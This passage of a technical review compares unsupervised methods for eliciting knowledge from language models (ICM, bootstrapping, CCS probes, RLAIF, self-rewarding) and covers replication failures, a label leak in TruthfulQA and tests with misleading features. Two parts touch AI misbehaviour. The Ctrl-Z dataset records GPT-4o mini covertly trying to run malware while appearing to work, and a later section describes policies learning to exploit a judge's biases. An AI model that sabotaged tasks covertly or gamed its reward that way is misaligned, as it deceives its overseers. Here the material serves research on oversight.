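The previous sections judged each simple method mostly by experiments that left out ICM. The closest published comparison is *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a January 2026 AI Alignment Forum post in which Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to find out which parts of ICM produce its results. Fabien Roger is an author of both this post and the original ICM paper, so the two are not fully independent. The post covers only self-labelling methods and includes no reinforcement learning run, so it doesn't test votes, confidence rewards or self-rewarding.

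### Taking ICM apart

Shrivastava and colleagues list five features of ICM that could explain its accuracy. It starts from a prompt with a few random labels, bases later labels on earlier ones, tends to reject doubtful labels, repairs contradictions, and maximizes mutual predictability. They built simple methods from the first four, without the explicit search for mutual predictability.

| Method | Where the labels come from |
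|---|---|
| Random few-shot | a prompt whose example labels are random, half true and half false |
| Repaired random few-shot | the same, with contradictions among the predictions repaired |
| Repaired zero-shot | predictions from a prompt with no examples, repaired |
| Bootstrapping | predictions from one round serve as the prompt's examples in the next |
| Confident bootstrapping | the same, using only the most confident predictions as examples |
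| Repaired bootstrapping | bootstrapping with repair after every round |

The datasets and base models were those of the ICM paper: Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K, and Llama 3.1 70B for Alpaca, TruthfulQA and the blog-author task. The team used the labels in two ways. For prompting, bootstrapping took three steps:

1. Label a random part of the training set zero-shot.
2. Put eight of those predictions in each prompt and label another part of the training set.
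3. Put 128 of the new predictions in each prompt and label the test examples.

Each prompt had equal numbers of "True" and "False" examples, so the method relies on roughly balanced classes, as confidence filtering does through its class quota.

For fine-tuning, the last training labels came from 32-example prompts. The team labelled 512 training examples, fine-tuned the model on them, and used the updated model to label the next 512. They repeated this for three passes over the 2,560 training examples, or 15 rounds in total. The final model then labelled the test examples zero-shot.

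### Results with about 2,000 training examples

The next table shows the share of the gap that each method recovered, as a range across datasets. For prompting, the gap is between the accuracy of zero-shot prompting and that of many-shot prompting with golden labels. For fine-tuning, it is between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on golden labels.

| Method | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
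| Random few-shot | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Repaired bootstrapping | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The original paper reports that fine-tuning on ICM's labels recovered about 96% of the gap on GSM8K and 97% on TruthfulQA. Repaired bootstrapping therefore recovers a similar share without any search.

The benefit of bootstrapping varied by dataset. On Alpaca, random labels in the prompt worked about as well as golden ones, so bootstrapping could add almost nothing. On GSM8K, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, but accuracy then levelled off at about 61%, while prompts with golden labels kept improving to about 68% at 16 examples. One round of bootstrapping did little to close that gap, and a second round was needed for much improvement. On TruthfulQA, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 13 points, and each round of bootstrapping brought it closer to the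 accuracy with golden examples.

The blog-author task is an exception. Random examples there did significantly worse than no examples, so uninformative labels can hurt accuracy even when they are only meant to convey the format. A single round of bootstrapping still matched prompting with golden labels, but this is not much of an achievement because zero-shot and golden many-shot accuracy were only about three points apart in this replication.

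Fine-tuning on repaired zero-shot labels is the baseline that the ICM paper most obviously lacked. It nearly matched fine-tuning on golden labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, with no example labels in the prompt and no search. It fell short on TruthfulQA, where bootstrapping helped. The good results depended on relabelling with the updated model during training. Labelling the whole training set once and keeping those labels fixed gave significantly worse results on the small training sets.

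Selecting confident labels added little. With one round of bootstrapping, it improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, the only one of the three main datasets where the model's confidence was a good guide to correctness, but after two rounds it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping. Further rounds or longer prompts also added at most one or two points. Starting from random few-shot predictions instead of zero-shot ones made little difference. The gains therefore seem to come from having some labelled examples, improving them once or twice, and removing contradictions.

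### Results with about 30,000 training examples

GSM8K and Alpaca both have over ten times more labelled training data than Wen and colleagues used. Training on the full sets added about 10 points with golden labels but usually nothing with the simple methods. The runs that collapsed fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes over the data.

The runs differed in number of training rounds as well as training set size. At 512 examples per round, a pass over 30,000 examples takes about 59 rounds, so a run that collapsed during its second pass had already relabelled data between 59 and 117 times. The small runs stopped after about 15 rounds. The collapse may therefore come from the number of times the model learned from its own output, and a small dataset might also collapse if the model trained on it for as many rounds.

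*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical paper that shares an author, Tianyi Qiu, with the post, gives a reason to suspect the repeated updates. According to the paper, iterative training, in which each round continues from the last round's model, usually ends in collapse, and it is safer to return to the starting model each round and train it on the current labels. Shrivastava and colleagues used iterative training.

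Repairing the labels before training prevented the collapse, but the repaired random few-shot and bootstrapped labels gave no better results on the large sets than on the small ones. This supports their view that the model was learning something new from the golden labels, which it could not do from its own. Nobody has tested whether ICM's labels would do better on sets this large.

### The trailing space and the leaked labels

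Removing the stray space at the end of the original prompts helped random few-shot prompts more than zero-shot ones, so the original experiments probably understated how much a model gains from just seeing the task format. ICM's search used the same prompts, so its scores might also have been higher without the space.

The problem with TruthfulQA is more serious, because it lets golden labels into a method that is supposed to use none. Each question has several answers, and more than one can be correct. Wen and colleagues describe the consistency rule as "two different answers cannot both be true". According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule actually required answers with the same golden label to receive the same label, and answers with opposite golden labels to receive opposite labels.

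In a made-up example, someone asks what happens to chewing gum after you swallow it. The truth score is positive when the model favours "True".

| Answer | Golden label | Truth score | No repair | Only one answer can be true | Groups from golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It leaves your body within days | true | 2.0 | true | true | true |
| It passes through you undigested | true | −0.3 | false | false | true |
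| It stays in your stomach for seven years | false | 0.9 | true | false | false |
| It sticks to your heart | false | −0.5 | false | false | false |
| Correct labels | | | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The groups show which answers belong together but not which are true. The model therefore makes one decision instead of four, and can base it on the answer that is easiest for it to judge. Here, its confidence about the first answer also determines its judgement of the second, which it would otherwise have got wrong.

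Several contradictory answers to one question can all be false. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of the largest European city that does not host its national government, for which the dataset's false answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. These four share a golden label, so they must all be labelled true or all be labelled false. Labelling four contradictory answers true produces an odd set of examples, so the all-false labelling may get a better mutual predictability score for that reason alone. The simple repair rule does not check for contradictions within a group. It marks as true the group that contains the answer with the highest truth score, as long as that score is above zero. If that answer were Saint Petersburg, the rule would mark all four false answers true.

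Shrivastava and colleagues kept the leaky rule so that their results would be comparable, but warn that it may have raised the scores of both ICM and their own repaired methods. Nobody has measured by how much. Two results suggest that the leak does not fully explain high scores on TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues' results there were only moderately worse without the consistency rules, and repaired zero-shot labels fell short of golden ones even with the leak.

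The rule for GSM8K does not leak in this way, because anyone can see which solutions give the same number, but it can introduce errors. Wen and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if its intermediate steps were also right. A solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning therefore has the golden label "false", but repair gives it the same label as a sound solution with the same answer.

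### Reruns of ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues wanted to run ICM with the corrected prompt but could not get the published code to work reliably. Label accuracy on Alpaca fell from about 75% to about 46%. On the blog-author task, accuracy reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%.

Random guessing does not easily explain the fall in accuracy on Alpaca. If the search had kept its early labels and guessed the rest at random, overall accuracy should have stayed above 50%. More likely, it replaced correct labels with wrong ones or settled on a rule that contradicted the human preferences.

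The ICM team confirmed that these runs used the same settings as the paper, and other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems. However, the ICM team replicated its results with separate code, and other groups have obtained good labels from ICM on other tasks, as Alizadeh and colleagues did on moral judgements. The method evidently can work, but those successes do not explain why the public code failed on two of the original datasets.

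Independent replications are few and small. The developer mychiffonn, in *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, reimplemented the search without consistency repair and ran it four times on 100 TruthfulQA examples. Accuracy was between 56% and 60%, about the level of zero-shot prompting in the original paper. The repository lists different models among the possible reasons for the low score, so the result is weak evidence against ICM. A reader who was replicating the method commented on the forum announcement by Wen and colleagues, crediting part of ICM's success to the words that name the task in each prompt, such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness", an advantage the simple methods share.

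The authors' response has been limited. Jiaxin Wen, the lead author, argued in a forum comment that unsupervised elicitation methods "definitely have the potential to scale to the superhuman regime", but was replying to a different objection. The January 2026 revision of the ICM paper does not discuss the reproduction problems or add the simple baselines.

### Why the search is expensive

To decide whether to keep a new label, ICM has to calculate mutual predictability for the whole labelled set. That takes one forward pass per labelled example, because the model must predict each label from all the others. The earlier calculations are no use, since one new label changes the prompt for every other example. If the search considered just one new label at each step and always kept it, labelling $n$ examples would take

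$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

forward passes. Doubling the number of labels roughly quadruples the work. Bootstrapping needs one pass per example in each round, so its cost grows in proportion to $n$:

| Examples to label | ICM, at least | Bootstrapping, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32,896 | 768 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 3,000 |
| 2,560 | 3,278,080 | 7,680 |

ICM's actual compute use is higher, because the search needed two to four iterations per label and comparing the possible repairs for each contradiction takes further calculations. The prompts also get longer as the labelled set grows.

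The reported running times are for Llama 3.1 70B on four Nvidia H200 chips. ICM took hours to label 256 examples. Bootstrapping took about 40 minutes to label 1,000 examples from the same dataset with prompts of up to 128 examples, and a few minutes with prompts of up to 32.

Splitting the data into batches reduces the compute needed. Labelling 2,048 examples in a single search would take about 2.1 million passes, while eight separate searches over 256 examples each would take about 263,000 in total. But mutual predictability then links only the labels within a batch, and each search could settle on a different rule. The scalable variant of ICM avoids the quadratic growth in compute by fine-tuning instead of prompting.

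### What the comparison leaves open

Because the reruns failed, Shrivastava and colleagues copied ICM's scores from the original paper. Their charts therefore compare ICM, run with the trailing space in its prompts, with methods run without it, and this difference could hide a real advantage for ICM. They can conclude that simple methods come close to golden labels on these small benchmarks, but not that ICM's labels would be no better under the same conditions. The test also favours every self-labelling method, since the training sets were roughly balanced, each example had an objective answer, and no misleading feature was more salient than the truth.

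One small experiment compares mutual predictability with a rival, CCS, on equal terms, using probes, which read a label from the model's activations. A probing version of ICM searches for consistent labels that a probe can predict well on examples left out of its training. When a commenter tried this on Llama 2 13B, it recovered almost the whole gap on some standard truth datasets. Shrivastava and colleagues later found that CCS did about as well on several datasets, and that both were often close to a probe trained on golden labels.

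They attribute the similarity to the geometry of the activations. If the true and false examples form two well-separated groups, a boundary fitted to most of the examples will also classify the rest correctly, so the labels are easy to predict from one another. CCS also favours a wide separation, because it rewards confident probabilities. With both methods limited to a probe, ICM lost most of its original lead over CCS, which strengthens the suspicion that much of that lead came from training the whole model.

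### Bootstrapping as approximate coherence

Leaving out the search doesn't remove mutual predictability altogether. In bootstrapping, the model chooses each new label with earlier labels in its prompt, so the new label will tend to fit them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* makes this connection precise. Its measure of coherence for a set of labels is

$$\chi = \sum_{n} \log_2 P(y_n \mid x_n,\; \text{labels } 1 \text{ to } n-1)$$

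which is the logarithm of the labels' joint probability, a close relative of ICM's mutual predictability. The paper considers a procedure that picks whole sets of labels with probability proportional to $2^{\beta\chi}$. When $\beta$ is 1, each set comes up as often as the model's own probabilities imply. As $\beta$ grows, the procedure increasingly picks the single most coherent set.

Bootstrapping picks labels one at a time, with each probability raised to the power $\beta$ and rescaled. At $\beta = 1$ the two procedures are identical, because multiplying the successive probabilities gives the joint probability. Near 1, the paper proves that the total variation distance between them (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes) is $O(|\beta - 1|)$, meaning at most a constant times $|\beta - 1|$.

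Further from 1, they can disagree completely. Suppose a model has to label two claims about a town, "it rained last night" and "the pavement is wet". If it rained, the pavement is certainly wet, but if it didn't rain, a street cleaner may have wetted the pavement.

| Rained | Wet | Joint probability | One at a time, $\beta = 2$ | Whole set, $\beta = 2$ | One at a time, always the likeliest | Whole set, always the likeliest |
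|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0 | 1 |
| false | true | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| false | false | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The model gives rain on its own a probability of 0.40, so if it labels one claim at a time and always takes the likelier label, it starts by labelling rain "false" and never reaches the most probable pair. The pair it does reach has a higher expected number of correct labels, 1.35 compared with 1.15, because "false" is the likelier label for rain. A more coherent set of labels is therefore not always more accurate.

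Shrivastava and colleagues always took the more probable label, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, a case the theorem does not support. Their method also works in rounds and puts only a sample of earlier labels in each prompt, while the theorem covers adding labels one by one to a growing list. The proof assumes that the model's predictions stabilize as examples accumulate and that the order of the examples doesn't matter, though the paper says it is unclear how well the assumption about order holds for prompting. The theory makes it plausible that bootstrapping and ICM often end up with similar labels, but the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

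The paper's own experiments give coherence some support as a signal. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and also solutions that were deliberately wrong but convincing. A tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it read them individually. A second score measured how much more probable the solutions to related problems became when the model read them together, and the honest solutions scored higher on it. This does not show how coherence compares with the judges used in RLAIF or self-rewarding, although the paper presents it as coherence beating a model-as-judge. The "judge" score was only the total log-probability of the text, not a verdict that the small model was asked to give.

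Another experiment had the same problem as the ICM reruns. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a chat model, answered 100 GSM8K questions, then repeatedly answered some of them again with its other answers in the prompt. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires golden labels. In early trials, some runs collapsed, so the researchers sampled half of the new answers from the starting prompt to keep the model close to its original behaviour. On 200 questions outside the set, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

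Answers can also become more coherent in ways unrelated to truth. In a demonstration that the researchers describe as lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 science questions and four emotional ones over 2,048 rounds, each time with its other answers in view. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model answered a question about photosynthesis with "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". A measure of how well the answers fit together would improve as they became more alike in this way.

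## Tests on data with misleading features, few errors or no right answer

On GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA, both ICM and much simpler methods came close to golden labels. Those benchmarks are easy because they have balanced classes, definite answers and salient truth, which real tasks often lack. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published datasets that each lack one of these three properties, and no method they tried did reliably well on any of the three problems.

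### How a probe can find the wrong feature

The problem of misleading features first arose with the probing method CCS. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* justified CCS by arguing that few features other than truth are likely to be consistent between a claim and its denial. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can have this consistency.

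Take any such feature, for instance whether the question mentions an animal, and let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Let the probe output $p^+ = h$ for the "Yes" version of the text and $p^- = 1 - h$ for the "No" version. The CCS formula then gives

$$\big(h - (1 - (1 - h))\big)^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0 + 0$$

Zero is the lowest possible CCS loss, so a probe that detects animals does as well as one that detects truth. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the formula, shows that any CCS probe can be converted into one that gives arbitrary answers and has exactly the same loss.

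These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A probe that takes a weighted sum of activations may be unable to represent some features, and the result also depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They used film reviews, which the probe was meant to sort into positive and negative, and trained 50 probes per setting from different random starting values.

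In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review as hers. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

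A third experiment is harder to explain that way. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt's examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave wrong answers about companies, as Alice would, while doing well on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods still mostly gave the right topic.

Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same weakness. A language model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so adding more consistency rules would not distinguish that knowledge from the beliefs.

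Wen and colleagues claim that mutual predictability addresses this challenge. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* argues that it might, because pretraining makes most "coherent-but-false" sets of labels score poorly when they contradict the text the model learned from. This protection is strongest against falsehoods that few people write down. It is weaker against popular misconceptions, which are common in pretraining text, and there is little protection against misleading features in the prompt itself.

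### How the harder datasets work

Canavan and colleagues built their tests from existing data:

| Missing property | Dataset | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth is the most salient feature | GSM8K, pairs of solutions | pick the correct solution | a professor endorses one at random, or one has odd punctuation or a changed tense |
| Truth is the most salient feature | LIAR, political statements | judge factual accuracy | statements also lean left or right, regardless of accuracy |
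| Truth is the most salient feature | Civil Comments, from news sites | judge one quality, such as sexual explicitness | comments also vary in another quality, such as toxicity |
| Balanced classes | GSM8K, single solutions | rank correct solutions above incorrect ones | 0% to 100% of the training solutions are correct |
| Balanced classes | Ctrl-Z, sequences of ten shell commands | rank safe sequences above malicious ones | 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences are safe |
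| Definite answers | GSM8K mixed with political claims | be confident about maths only | the political claims are matters of value |

The Ctrl-Z data come from an experiment in which GPT-4o mini carried out computing tasks. It worked honestly in some runs and in others tried to download and run a dummy malware file while appearing to do the task. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but no commands in the malicious ones, so a method could tell some of the safe sequences apart by style alone.

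All methods used Llama 3.1 base models, which judged each statement without written reasoning. The prompting methods were zero-shot, few-shot with random labels, and bootstrapping. The probes were a random direction, CCS, and principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the direction along which activations vary most. Another probe, for easy-to-hard generalization, was trained on labels from an easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers) in the hope that it would transfer to the hard task. Few-shot prompts and probes with golden labels served as ceilings.

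Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping in place of ICM because Shrivastava and colleagues had found it about as accurate with much less compute. They ran no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning method, so the results do not directly cover most of the methods that compete with ICM. They also used labels to set up the probes. They chose the layer on which CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K, and for the unsupervised probes they chose whichever direction ranked the test examples better.

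### When something is more salient than the truth

In the professor test, the prompt includes the sentence "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the number from one of the two solutions. The professor is right half the time, so the endorsement gives no information about which solution is correct. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy compared with the unmodified problems. Most lost less than 5 points with odd punctuation and less than 2 with a changed tense. Canavan and colleagues infer that an expert's endorsement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

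On LIAR, when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning better than factual accuracy, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the labels from every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning better. The 8-billion-parameter Llama may have learned little about the facts behind many of these statements, so political leaning may be the only pattern it can label consistently. Whatever the cause, a user without labels would not know that the methods were labeling political leaning instead of factual correctness.

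Civil Comments gave a similar result, except for bootstrapping. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, nearly every method's labels matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapping followed the prompt better, which is mild evidence that examples labelled by the model can keep it on the intended task, although they did not on LIAR.

A hypothetical calculation shows why ICM could have trouble with the professor test. Suppose that, for 100 pairs, the model predicts each label from the others with probability 0.98 when the labels follow the professor and 0.85 when they follow correct arithmetic. Neither set contains a contradiction, since the professor never endorses both solutions. With $\alpha = 50$, the professor's labels score $5{,}000 \times \ln 0.98 \approx -101$ and the correct labels score $5{,}000 \times \ln 0.85 \approx -813$. The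 professor's labels therefore score much higher, even though only half of them are right.

The search might still reach the correct labels, because it adds them one at a time and the prompt asks which solution is "more correct". If the early labels mostly followed the arithmetic, later ones could too. The calculation covers only what the objective rewards, so finding out where the search ends up would require running ICM on these data. The published tests of ICM do not include a planted distraction like this. The poem test had the opposite problem, because the preference it tested was not salient at all.

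### When errors are rare

Unbalanced data should be especially bad for probes that, like CCS, group statements by whether they end in "Yes" or "No" and subtract each group's average activation. If every training claim is false, every version ending in "Yes" is a false statement and every version ending in "No" is a true one, so the subtraction removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues therefore expected probes to struggle on such data, as they wrote in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a post about the paper.

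The GSM8K results only partly matched this argument. CCS and PCA did significantly worse than on balanced data when every training solution was correct, but as well or better when every solution was wrong. The researchers do not explain the difference, but wrong solutions may vary more in how obviously wrong they are, which would leave the probe something to learn from.

The shell-command test used AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen safe sequence higher than a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. That probe's training data contains no shell commands, so the share of safe ones cannot affect it. With the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while CCS reached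 about 0.75 on balanced data.

A method that scores 0.75 ranks one pair in four in the wrong order. Performance was already low on balanced data, which the post attributes to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences are similar in length, so sorting them by length reveals almost nothing about which are malicious. Malicious sequences are also rare, so confidence filtering with an equal quota per class, for instance, would have to label many safe sequences as malicious.

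### When there is no right answer

For the last test, GPT-4o mini rewrote political statements as answers to questions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and kept only claims that nobody could mark as objectively correct or incorrect. A good method would give correct maths solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured relative confidence as

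$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

where $G$ and $P$ are the scores on maths and politics, $\mathrm{Var}$ is how widely they spread, and $\mu$ is their average. Suppose half of the maths scores are +3 and half are −3:

| Scores on political claims | Relative confidence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| all 0 | 100% | confident only about maths |
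| half +3, half −3 | 50% | equally confident about both |
| all +6 | 33% | separates politics from maths, not true from false |

Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the political and maths scores have the same average, a result below 60% means that the political scores are spread at least four-fifths as widely as the maths scores. CCS failed because it separated the two kinds of example, as in the table's last row. Bootstrapping ranked the maths solutions well but gave equally confident scores to the political claims, and it marked all the politically liberal answers correct. It had found a rule that is consistent across the political claims but doesn't answer the question.

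A probe trained with labels did well, so the activations did contain the information needed to distinguish questions with an objective answer from those without one. However, the probe was trained with a target of 0.5 for the political claims, and an unsupervised method isn't told which claims those are. The researchers also acknowledge that mixing school maths with politics is unrealistic, and that the sharp difference between the two kinds of text made some methods more likely to sort by source.

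### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues combined many probes, hoping that at least one would track the truth. They used 128 or 256 random probes or PCA components and weighted them in one of two ways. Under consensus weighting, each new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the existing ensemble on more than half of the examples and −1 otherwise. Easy-data weighting gives more weight to probes that rank the number comparisons well, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on this easy data gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

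Ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political-leaning feature on LIAR but not the toxicity feature on Civil Comments. When most of the probes pick up the same wrong feature, the ensemble reinforces it. Easy examples, such as number comparisons, can expose a probe that tracks political leaning, because leaning does not help with comparing numbers, but they cannot expose a probe that defers to experts if no expert appears in them.

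The other remedy was to mix easy labelled data into training by adding the usual supervised loss on number comparisons to the CCS loss on the hard task. This also helped sometimes, but not reliably. Training the easy-to-hard probe on a wider set of easy tasks gave similar results in early trials on GSM8K. On the professor test, normalizing activations within clusters, a method designed to suppress distracting features, did not appreciably improve results, and rescaling the probes so that their scores were equally spread made the ensembles worse.

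### What should carry over to rewards and filters

None of these tests included a judge-based reward, a majority vote or a confidence filter, so what follows is inference.

The results apply most directly to model-as-judge. In the professor test, the model picks the more correct of two solutions, which is almost exactly what an RLAIF judge does. A base model that judges without reasoning should therefore make the same errors as zero-shot prompting, which on LIAR followed political leaning when the prompt asked about facts. Reinforcement learning could make these errors worse, because a policy can learn to write text with the feature that sways the judge, as happened with stock phrases in self-rewarding. Judges that reason in writing, or chat models trained with human labels to resist flattery, might do better. A fixed judge's verdicts do not depend on how many examples are malicious, so class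 imbalance should affect training on those verdicts more than the verdicts themselves.

Majority votes should be less sensitive to punctuation and tense, because a program compares only the final answers. A prompt that endorses a wrong answer is a greater danger, because the vote rewards that answer if it becomes the most common one. Claims without a right answer would also cause trouble. With two possible labels, the vote reward turns a slight preference for one label into near-certainty. Bootstrapping came to mark every liberal answer correct, which looks like a prompt-based version of the same process, although reinforcement learning might not produce the same result.

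Confidence filters rely on the model being less sure when it is wrong or when there is no right answer. The political claims violate that assumption. If the model's confidence has the same distribution on political opinions as on maths solutions, any threshold keeps the same proportion of each, and training then treats the opinions as facts. A salient feature can also defeat the filter, because the model may be surest about labels that follow a professor's endorsement.

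### Why nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice. If the method picks up the wrong feature there, no test set can reveal it, and the failure may go unnoticed until it has serious consequences. Good GSM8K scores give little reassurance, because GSM8K may not contain the feature that misleads the method.

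Without ground-truth labels, all the available signals can look good even when a method has learned the wrong feature. Labels that follow a professor's opinion are consistent, easy to predict from one another and probably confident. A CCS probe for the wrong feature can have the lowest possible loss. Collapse is sometimes visible, for example as a sudden jump in the vote reward, but a method that finds a salient wrong feature at the start may show no change.

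Agreement between different methods is not reliable evidence that they have found the truth. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would, although PCA, unlike CCS, does not use the consistency between a claim and its denial. Two methods that both pick up the most salient feature will agree even if that feature is not the truth.

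Without correct labels, choosing a prompt is also guesswork. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues found that probes on Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt began with instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. They could identify the better prompt only because they had the labels.

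## How to design a fair comparison

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run ICM, self-rewarding reinforcement learning, RLAIF and confidence filtering on the same base model. Shrivastava and colleagues compared ICM's published scores with bootstrapping and confident selection, but ran no reinforcement learning. Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and probes but not fine-tuning. He and colleagues studied rewards built from votes and token probabilities, but excluded general self-rewarding methods. They say researchers have tried such rewards on different model families and in different evaluation settings without comparing them systematically.

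Some reinforcement learning papers control part of the comparison well. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares true answers, distance from uniform, negative entropy and majority votes as rewards, all with GRPO, so the update rule stays the same. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) reports each base model's score before training (the floor) and after training on true answers (the ceiling). Averaged over eight benchmarks, the label-free method Self-Harmony raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 17.2% to 27.4%, while training on true answers raised it to 34.1%, so Self-Harmony recovered about 60% of the gap. But Self-Harmony beat training on true answers by about two points on the science benchmark GPQA and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, so a ranking of methods can depend on which benchmarks are averaged.

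The next table describes the methods as researchers have usually run them, which is often not how a fair comparison would run them.

| Method | Source of signal | Human-derived inputs | Type of task | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | how well each label follows from the others | task wording, consistency rules, golden-label groups on TruthfulQA | choosing from a few labels | grows with the square of the number of labels | label accuracy falls partway through the search |
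| Bootstrapping | the model's earlier labels, reused as examples | task wording, balanced examples, often consistency rules | choosing from a few labels | one pass per item per round | near-chance accuracy after many rounds of fine-tuning |
| Confidence filtering | probability of the model's own label | task wording, assumed class balance | choosing from a few labels | one pass per item per round | confident misconceptions stay in, rare classes get wrong labels |
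| RLAIF | a judge's verdict | a chat model as judge, written principles, prompts picked by agreement with people | any text | judging, usually a reward model, then reinforcement learning | responses that exploit the judge's biases |
| Self-rewarding | the trained model's own grades | human answers and graded examples, in most versions | any text | several responses and grades per prompt | inflated grades, stock phrases, longer responses |
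| Majority vote | the model's most common answer | a program that extracts and matches answers | short answers that a program can compare | many solutions per question | one answer to every question |
| Confidence reward | token probabilities while writing | none in the reward itself | any text, though mostly tested on maths | little beyond the reinforcement learning | repetitive text, or rising confidence with falling accuracy |

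### Human inputs other than labels

"Unsupervised" usually means that nobody labelled the training examples, which leaves room for other kinds of human help. Lao (2026) makes this argument about computer vision in *Position: Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*. A photographer who centres a tiger in the frame and a curator who keeps the picture have both decided what the main object is, even if neither writes the word "tiger". Lao examined the 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title at the computer vision conference CVPR from 2020 to 2025, and found that a growing share relied on a pretrained model that was not part of the paper's own contribution.

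Lao's main worry is that when a method builds on someone else's pretrained model, readers may credit the method with abilities the model already had. ICM's dependence on a capable base model is explicit, since elicitation presupposes one. With ICM, readers may instead credit the search with what the prompt or the consistency rules contributed.

Lao deliberately avoids criticizing individual papers and calls the CVPR counts descriptive, so the counts show a change in practice, not a mistaken conclusion. The language-model literature has clearer cases. Yuan and colleagues started their self-rewarding loop from 3,200 human answers, and the ICM experiments used golden labels to form the TruthfulQA groups.

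A comparison doesn't have to settle which methods deserve the name "unsupervised" as long as readers can see what each one received. One objection is that the line between supervised and unsupervised is mostly semantic, since every learning system depends on human choices. Lao accepts that these choices are unavoidable but replies that this makes the assumptions behind them more worth stating, which seems right for a comparison.

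Lao proposes that authors disclose any pretrained model, whether it stays frozen, what data it learned from, how people selected the training data, which invariances the method enforces, and whether anyone tuned on the evaluation data. An invariance means that a certain change, such as flipping a photograph left to right, should make no difference. Flipping is harmless for most objects but can reverse the meaning of a road sign. Consistency rules must also fit the task. The rule that two different answers cannot both be true suits a maths problem with one numerical answer, but not a TruthfulQA question with several true answers.

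For language models, the list of inputs has to be longer:

| Human input | Where it has entered | Treatment in a fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers and graded examples | self-rewarding, Constitutional AI | leave out |
| Human-labelled training of the judge | RLAIF, labels from GPT-4o | use the base model as judge |
| Wording of the task or principle | every method that uses a prompt | fix one wording before scoring anything |
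| Choosing a prompt by agreement with people | RLAIF | leave out |
| Consistency rules | ICM, repaired bootstrapping | allow only rules that follow from the items' text, and offer them to every method |
| Class balance | bootstrapping prompts, confidence filtering | allow only where the task's format guarantees it |
| Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy | many training runs | leave out |

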